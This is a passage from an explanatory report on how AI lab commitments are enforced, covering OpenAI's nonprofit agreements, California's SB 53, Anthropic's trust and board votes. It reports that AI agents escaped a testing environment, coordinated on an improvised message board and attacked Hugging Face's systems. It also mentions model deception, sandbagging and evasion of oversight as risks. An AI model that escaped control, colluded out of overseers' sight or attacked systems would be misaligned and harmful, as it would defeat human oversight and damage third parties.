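If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can sue the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement contains no schedule of fines. The attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of mission or control, which leaves time to go to court but does not include the power to veto the change. The attorney general also keeps the older power to act against the nonprofit's directors for neglecting their duties. Enforcement depends on the judgment of elected officials. The public is not a party to the agreement, and OpenAI and the attorney general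 can end it at any time by mutual written consent.

### How critics scored the first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, rated the company's compliance with 20 commitments. OpenAI did not take part in the scoring.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Power over directors; unchanged mission; publication of the Charter |
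| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Independent board committees and conflict-of-interest policies |
| Potentially non-compliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director serving only the nonprofit; the annual report |

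Even these critics did not rate OpenAI as definitely in breach of anything. However, the eight presumptions mostly reflect a lack of public information. The public can read the Charter on the website, but not the contract that sets out what the PBC must provide to the nonprofit.

The most serious charge, that OpenAI breached its commitment on mission-only decisions, rests largely on a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. The incident is good evidence that OpenAI's precautions failed but weaker evidence of a breach, because directors can make a bad safety decision without considering profit. Proving the breach would require board minutes or testimony. California has opened an investigation into the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published about a year after the agreement.

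The charge about independent directors depends on how "independent" is defined. If the term excludes only employees, OpenAI easily complies, because Altman is the only director who works there. Not For Private Gain objects that most directors have business ties to OpenAI, including two who joined in July 2026 and run companies that are significant customers. The agreement lets the PBC's board decide whether such ties matter. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company, about two months after the agreement, while Altman, Brockman and another director personally held shares in Cerebras.

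One of the open items closed on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, when OpenAI's nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a director who does not sit on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had satisfied the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", since nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. It also marked OpenAI down for dropping safety from its mission statement, but that wording appeared in a tax filing. The agreement protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which has not changed.

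OpenAI does not seem to have answered these scores point by point, but it has defended itself elsewhere. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. In an essay of 30 November 2026, reported in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote that its September pause in training had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Accepting such a disadvantage is some evidence that directors put safety before revenue, though OpenAI is describing its own conduct.

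OpenAI also points to its philanthropy. In March 2026 its nonprofit pledged to give at least $1 billion over the following year, for causes including medical research and making society more resilient to AI. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the nonprofit had granted only $7.6 million in 2024. Not For Private Gain replies that $1 billion is less than 1% of the nonprofit's stake, by then worth almost $200 billion, and that a private foundation would have to pay out 5%. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting, told WTOP News that an equally important question is whether the product itself serves humanity.

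The annual report would be the natural place for OpenAI to answer, but none had appeared when Not For Private Gain published its ratings in September 2026. The anniversary of the restructuring fell on 28 October, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has produced a report since. The agreement sets no date for the report, so OpenAI might argue that one produced after the end of the calendar year would still be annual.

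### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, one concept from OpenAI's Charter, AGI, had contractual force. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through OpenAI's announcements. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to it, and the nonprofit could decide what to do with it, including not selling it.

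A contract needs a firmer definition of AGI than a charter does. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is open to dispute. According to press reports in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That threshold is easier to measure, but it depends on profit rather than capability. A lucrative system could therefore meet it without matching people at most work. A very capable system might never meet it if OpenAI gave the system away.

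OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms again in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI before Microsoft lost its exclusive rights. But the new terms no longer denied Microsoft access to AGI itself, which Not For Private Gain considered a serious loss to the mission. On 27 April 2026, the companies announced that Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive and run until 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

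Unlike the Charter, the clause had a counterparty, Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake and a strong reason to go to court over what AGI meant. But Microsoft would have been defending its own licence, and the two companies could drop the clause whenever it suited them both. They did so four months before Altman predicted that AGI would arrive by the end of the year.

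## When does a lab's own safety policy become a legal duty?

Under California's SB 53, a large lab that departs from its own safety framework risks a civil penalty. A lab can't drop the statute the way OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their AGI clause, but it still writes the framework and can change it.

### How SB 53 creates the duty

The main obligations fall on "large frontier developers". The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total, so a developer can't avoid the law by training in stages.

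A voluntary policy then becomes an obligation in three steps:

1. The law requires a framework. The developer has to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally.
2. The developer writes the framework and publishes it on its website. It chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards.
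3. The developer must comply with what it wrote. Failing to do so is a violation in itself, even if nobody comes to harm.

California therefore lets each lab set its own standard on the subjects the law lists. The law does define the "catastrophic risk" that the framework must address. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

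A developer can revise its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The law doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one, so a developer can get out of a commitment by revising the framework, though it has to do so publicly.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

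Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and it materially increases catastrophic risk.

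Usually only insiders will know that a lab has departed from its framework, so the whistleblower rules are important. A developer may not punish employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation or a serious catastrophic danger. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

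Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Even for the smallest company with the full set of duties, the maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

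### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. After amendments it closely resembles SB 53, but developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so no lab could be in breach of it in late 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI published a proposal in June 2026 to write the California and New York laws and an Illinois bill into federal law.

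In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act. A signatory that ignores its own framework risks losing its main evidence of compliance, whereas in California a developer breaks the law by not following its framework.

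The EU duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the same date in its guide to OpenAI's compliance documents. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can decide that a developer's safeguards are inadequate under the Act, while California's attorney general can only hold a lab to its own framework.

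### The incentive to promise less

Suppose two labs test their models in the same way, but one has promised to use outside testers before every release and the other has written that it may consult them. If both skip the outside testers once, only the first has violated SB 53. A lab's lawyers will notice this, and their easiest way to reduce the risk is to soften the wording.

A framework that leaves out any of the ten subjects SB 53 requires does not comply. Customers, staff and journalists can also compare an old version with a new one. But the law has no rule against a vague framework that covers every subject.

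OpenAI is a good test case because it now has two frameworks. It last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. On 28 May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. This document is also the public summary of its framework under the EU code, so European regulators may hold a more detailed version.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework "watered-down" and compares four of its provisions with the older text:

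| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous capabilities | Stop further development once a model reaches the critical level | Do not deploy a model with unacceptable risk; no express duty to stop development |
| Outside testers | Work with third parties to evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from experts |
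| Who judges the risk | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | A "holistic judgment", with recommendations from the same group |
| Models in internal use | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight |

The change on outside testers clearly weakens OpenAI's promise. The change in who judges the risk is less clear-cut, because OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it approves deployments.

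The wording on internal use is probably the most important difference. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" risk from a model that circumvents oversight. OpenAI's framework covers only that example of internal-use risk, which makes it look narrower than the statute.

When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The new framework applies the "relevant parts" to specific regulatory obligations. This is a coherent reason for having two documents, and companies often separate legal compliance from internal policy. It also puts the stricter promises in the document with less legal force, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI separated the documents to achieve this.

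The older framework also carries some legal risk. SB 53 bans misleading public statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If OpenAI advertised the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, the attorney general could argue that the advertising was misleading.

OpenAI also added a category for loss of control to the new framework, so "watered-down" is an incomplete description. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Preparedness Framework has no such category, according to the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. Critics soon used the addition against OpenAI.

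### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the relevant document at the time, called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Fortune, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that risk level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released it without those safeguards.

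OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had said in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that the model lacked this ability. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. It is unclear whether a court would do the same with a safety framework. If it did not, a lab could benefit from its own unclear drafting.

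The Midas Project made further allegations in September, after OpenAI had published the new framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that they concerned three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had published no risk tiers under the new framework for any of them. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said of SB 53 and the labs, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but argued that they had to follow those rules once they had chosen them.

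OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published evaluations of the models under its Preparedness Framework, including a "critical" cyber rating for Astra, and it repeated that the framework was the foundation of its approach.

The allegation about missing tiers is weaker than it first appears, because OpenAI committed to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and set no tiers for harmful manipulation. The complaint about loss of control has a firmer basis. OpenAI wrote in the new framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. SB 53 separately requires a summary of the results. OpenAI should therefore have summarised any such assessment somewhere, and if it made none, it probably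 did not follow its framework.

Only the attorney general can take that argument to court under SB 53, and no such case was public by early December 2026. If a court found one violation for each of the three September allegations, the penalties could total at most $3 million.

### False safety promises as deceptive practices

California sued OpenAI over safety on 16 November 2026, but mainly under much older law. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

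The suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked its systems for about two and a half days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. The definitions in SB 53 help explain why, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

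Consumer protection law doesn't depend on those definitions. It generally prohibits a company from misleading customers about something that matters to them, whether in an advertisement, a blog post or a safety policy. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". On this theory, a lab's failure to follow its own policy is evidence that its public assurances were false.

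The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is far below SB 53's maximum, but the total could be large if the court counts each misled customer as a separate violation. The public nuisance claim depends on the danger OpenAI allegedly created, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had promised nothing.

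OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has ruled on any of these claims.

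Specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. A court would struggle to decide whether OpenAI is serving humanity, but it can check whether monitoring was switched on during a particular test. A lab could protect itself by promising less, though businesses and parents may be reluctant to use a product whose maker won't say it is safe.

Other states have used the same kind of law against OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that they falsely assured users that the product was safe. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states brought a consumer protection suit in October. These cases are mostly about harm to users, including children, and less about how OpenAI develops its models.

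The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, is investigating several labs. The New York Post broke the news on 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, and a senior FTC official confirmed the investigation to ABC News (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The official said the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. Keith (2026) writes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that an FTC spokesperson also confirmed the investigation, which had reportedly been under way for months.

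In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. As of 1 October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. Even if it finds one, it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

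## Can boards, trusts and ethics committees overrule management?

A board or committee inside the company could act while a release is still being planned, whereas courts and regulators usually act after something has gone wrong. Its power depends on who appoints its members, what they are told, what they can block, and who can remove them.

### Advisory boards

An advisory board can warn a company but cannot block its decisions. Google announced an external advisory council on AI in March 2019, the year after staff protests over a military drone project. Google chose the eight members and planned four meetings for that year. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before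 the council had given any advice.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018 and the next year took its advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board considered a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers and voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, along with wider public criticism, but members who have resigned can't use that pressure again.

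When Google bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale, but Google never disclosed who was on it. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. By then the founders could no longer refuse to sell, which had been their best leverage.

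### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had far more power. It chose its own members, whom investors could not remove, and it could dismiss the chief executive. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Sam Altman had helped design this structure, under which directors had no duty to increase profits. But the directors depended on management for information. Helen Toner, one of them, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

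On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them held equity in the company, which was worth over $80 billion, and venture capitalists were also pressing for Altman's return. He was chief executive again five days after his dismissal.

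Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. (Time counts three directors and two departures, apparently leaving out Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who voted for the dismissal and then signed the staff letter.)

The board had not tried to stop a model, so the crisis is weaker evidence that a safety-minded board cannot stop a lab than people often claim. A law firm later reviewed the events for OpenAI and found, according to the company's summary, that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its authority. But that authority had little practical effect once the staff and the main investor were ready to continue the business elsewhere.

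### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI rebuilt its board and in 2024 set up a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman for the first few months. The committee is now part of the nonprofit's board, which appoints its members. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, does not sit on the board of OpenAI's commercial company, the PBC.

Under the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, OpenAI's safety committee oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, and abolishing it would probably breach the agreements. But Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract that gives the committee its approval right nor the board resolution that defines its authority. Outsiders don't know whether the committee must approve a risky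 internal experiment, whether the full board could overrule it, or whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's sworn testimony in the Musk trial. He said the committee had formally requested two delays, and that it had also delayed models by often asking for information or more data before its final review. If a model can't be released until the committee finishes its review, the committee can delay the release by asking for more information, without formally requesting a delay.

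OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee asked for the delays, or how long they lasted. The lack of resistance that Kolter reported might mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

The committee can only act on what it knows, and it may not have known at the time about the events leading up to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI staff noticed AI agents from separate experiments exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not realise that this was significant. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and restarted its cybersecurity tests three days later. Employees made safety decisions at each of these points, but as of September 2026 it was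 not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

The committee's members are part-time directors. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it has hired people to give out grants. Without its own staff, the committee has to rely on OpenAI's employees to find and explain problems, and management can reorganise those employees. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, including its Preparedness team, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. Such changes can affect what the committee learns without changing its formal powers.

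The overlap between the two boards is another limit. Only Kolter and Paul Christiano, who was appointed in September 2026, sit on the nonprofit's board alone. Christiano is an unusual choice because he used to be a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The other directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they might have to halt a release in one role after supporting it in the other. One of them, Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is also chief executive of Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI.

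OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the sale.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written most of the OpenAI Charter. They chose a different structure for Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation with an ordinary board, but an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects some of the directors.

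During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told investors and customers who asked that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. At the time the trust elected only one of five directors, and an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat was possible. Her view looks more accurate than Israel's today, because the directors the trust elects are now entitled to a majority on the board, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. The trust itself still can't dismiss anyone except the directors it elects.

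The trust's share of the board was designed to rise from one director to two and then three out of five, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The article describes the trust as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a stated aim instead of for particular beneficiaries.

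A purpose trust has no beneficiary who could complain about the trustees, so the trust agreement lets Anthropic and some long-standing stockholders enforce it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as a possible loophole. It also reports one adviser's opinion that the arrangement is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules.

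The trust appoints its own trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In 2026, a business ethics professor replying to Stein-Perlman, a critic of the trust, counted only three: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The list leaves out Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic had announced, so either he had left or the count was wrong. None of the four is mainly known for technical work on keeping AI under control.

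### Who holds the votes

Anthropic set out its current structure in the prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026. It has five classes of shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explain in similar terms:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
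| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters only |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Each also owns ordinary shares carrying about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express. Together with the Class F share, these would give the seven co-founders about 61% of an ordinary vote if they all agreed. The Class F share expires about three years after fewer than three co-founders remain at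 the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

The trust can therefore decide who holds most of the board seats, while the founders can win any ordinary stockholder vote. According to the Los Angeles Times column, what would happen if the trustees concluded that the founders had lost their devotion to safety is one of the "murkier" parts of the arrangement. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read the prospectus and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. The employees' Class E shares exist for such special votes. Anthropic's original design already let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

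The founders also have some influence over who joins the board. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating committee to be fully independent. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used this exemption to put a founder, its president Daniela Amodei, on the committee, which gives her a formal role in choosing directors.

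### What the trust is told

Until recently, the trust's known rights to information were fairly limited. Its share entitled it to advance notice of certain major board actions. In April 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to require regular briefings for the trust. The revised policy also lets the trust request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, which estimate the risks from all its deployed models. Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval.

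The trustees have a real but narrow veto over reviewers. They could stop Anthropic from choosing a reviewer they consider too lenient, but a damning review would not automatically delay a model, because someone would still have to persuade the board. The new rights also come from a policy that Anthropic revises often, issuing four versions between February and May 2026.

### A vote on delaying a model

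Suppose Anthropic's management plans to release a model in two weeks. An outside expert has reviewed the latest risk report at the trust's request and concluded that the company has underestimated the danger. The trustees want a three-month delay. They can't order one, so the question goes to the board. Assume the trust elected four of the board's seven directors.

1. If those four support the delay, it passes by four votes to three. Each director has one vote, and the founders' 50.1% is irrelevant because stockholders do not vote on release dates. Investors would have little ground for complaint, since the prospectus warned them that Anthropic might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose.
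2. If one of the four sides with management, the delay fails by the same margin. The trust can then remove that director, elect another and hope for a new vote. This could easily take more than two weeks, and by then customers would be using the model.
3. If the delay passes and the chief executive ignores it, the board can dismiss him. The directors would have to consider whether the staff would follow him out, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.
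4. If the founders want to fight the decision, they can win an ordinary stockholder vote, but that doesn't let them replace the trust's directors. On Mowshowitz's reading, they would need the employees.

The trust therefore wins against the founders if its directors all vote together and most employees accept the result. It loses if one of those directors defects or enough employees side with the founders.

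How employees would vote is hard to predict. Zvi explains that their Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most would have the most say. They may be more willing than ordinary investors to give up revenue for safety. But the founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and employees may well trust colleagues they see every day more than trustees they have never met.

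The trust's directors aren't its delegates, either. Once elected, they have to weigh stockholders' interests along with the public benefit, and they may sincerely disagree with the trustees about the risk. This makes the second outcome quite plausible even if nobody puts pressure on them, because with a majority of one, only one director has to disagree.

### Do rare vetoes matter?

A body can influence decisions without voting anything down. Managers who expect Kolter's committee to ask for test results have a reason to run the tests earlier, and perhaps to hold back a model that would do badly. Outsiders would never know about a release that management decided not to propose. A formal right to ask questions also gives employees who are worried about a model somebody to tell. More broadly, Hadfield defended Anthropic's design on the grounds that its founders wanted a stable company that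 would not fall apart. A body that can influence a few directors may last longer than one whose only power is to dismiss the chief executive.

Sceptics can reply that these bodies have influence only as long as they ask for little. OpenAI's directors used their strongest power once, and most of them lost their seats. Staff could threaten to leave and Microsoft could offer to hire them, while the directors had no comparable leverage. At Anthropic, the founders have secured a majority of the ordinary vote, and the trustees can't threaten to withdraw money because they are financially independent of the company. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told Boston 25 News in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the "real test" will come when public benefit becomes costly.

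The evidence so far suggests that these bodies can constrain management somewhat. OpenAI's committee has caused delays, and Anthropic's trust has legal powers that pressure from staff and investors, like that seen at OpenAI, could not have removed in a weekend. But neither body is known to have imposed a long delay on managers who resisted.

For now, better information might add more to oversight than a stronger veto. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose the Safety and Security Committee's funding, staff numbers and access to the company's technology. Even two or three full-time investigators with access to experiment records might have recognised in May what the agents' message board meant. The committee could then have considered stopping the tests two months before the attack.

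## Do written principles change the work of engineers and product teams?

Most decisions about an AI product never reach a board. For example, an engineer picks a dataset, or a product manager decides that a known fault can wait until after launch. If written principles constrain a company, they should affect some choices like these.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, adopted a code of ethics for software development in 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it serves that purpose.

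They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was built on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to the same 11 scenarios, most of them based on questions that developers had posted in an online forum. In one, a developer could copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

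Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any scenario. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

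The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tests only what a detailed code adds to a general statement. The groups were small enough that it could have missed a modest effect. Participants also only said what they would do, with no manager waiting for the software and no employer enforcing the code.

Knowing about the real Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it said they would build the cheating software, a statistically significant difference from the other students. McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories might influence developers where a code of ethics does not. This is plausible, but students who remember such stories may already care more about ethics.

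The result also shouldn't be generalized to all codes. McNamara and colleagues adapted their method from a 1998 study of business students that likewise found no significant effect, but they cite several experiments in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions. *Effective, but not all the time* (2021), a later experiment on business codes, gives evidence that a code's formal design also matters.

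### How decoupling happens

The Stanford brief on AI ethics staff draws on 25 interviews from *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues. Most interviewees had worked on ethics at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people for interviews, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

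For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics practitioners in the United States between February and July 2023. The practitioners worked, or had recently worked, at eight companies that mainly sold software to businesses or ran social media platforms.

Both teams explain what they heard as decoupling, an idea that goes back to a 1977 paper by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. Outside pressure leads an organisation to adopt a policy that makes it look legitimate, but its managers may see little of what staff then do. For instance, a school principal can introduce a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

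Decoupling can mean that staff ignore the policy, or that they follow it without getting any closer to its goal. A company that measures bias in every model and then releases the biased ones has the second problem. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics especially prone to this second problem, partly because the results are hard to measure.

The interviews suggest four ways in which this happens.

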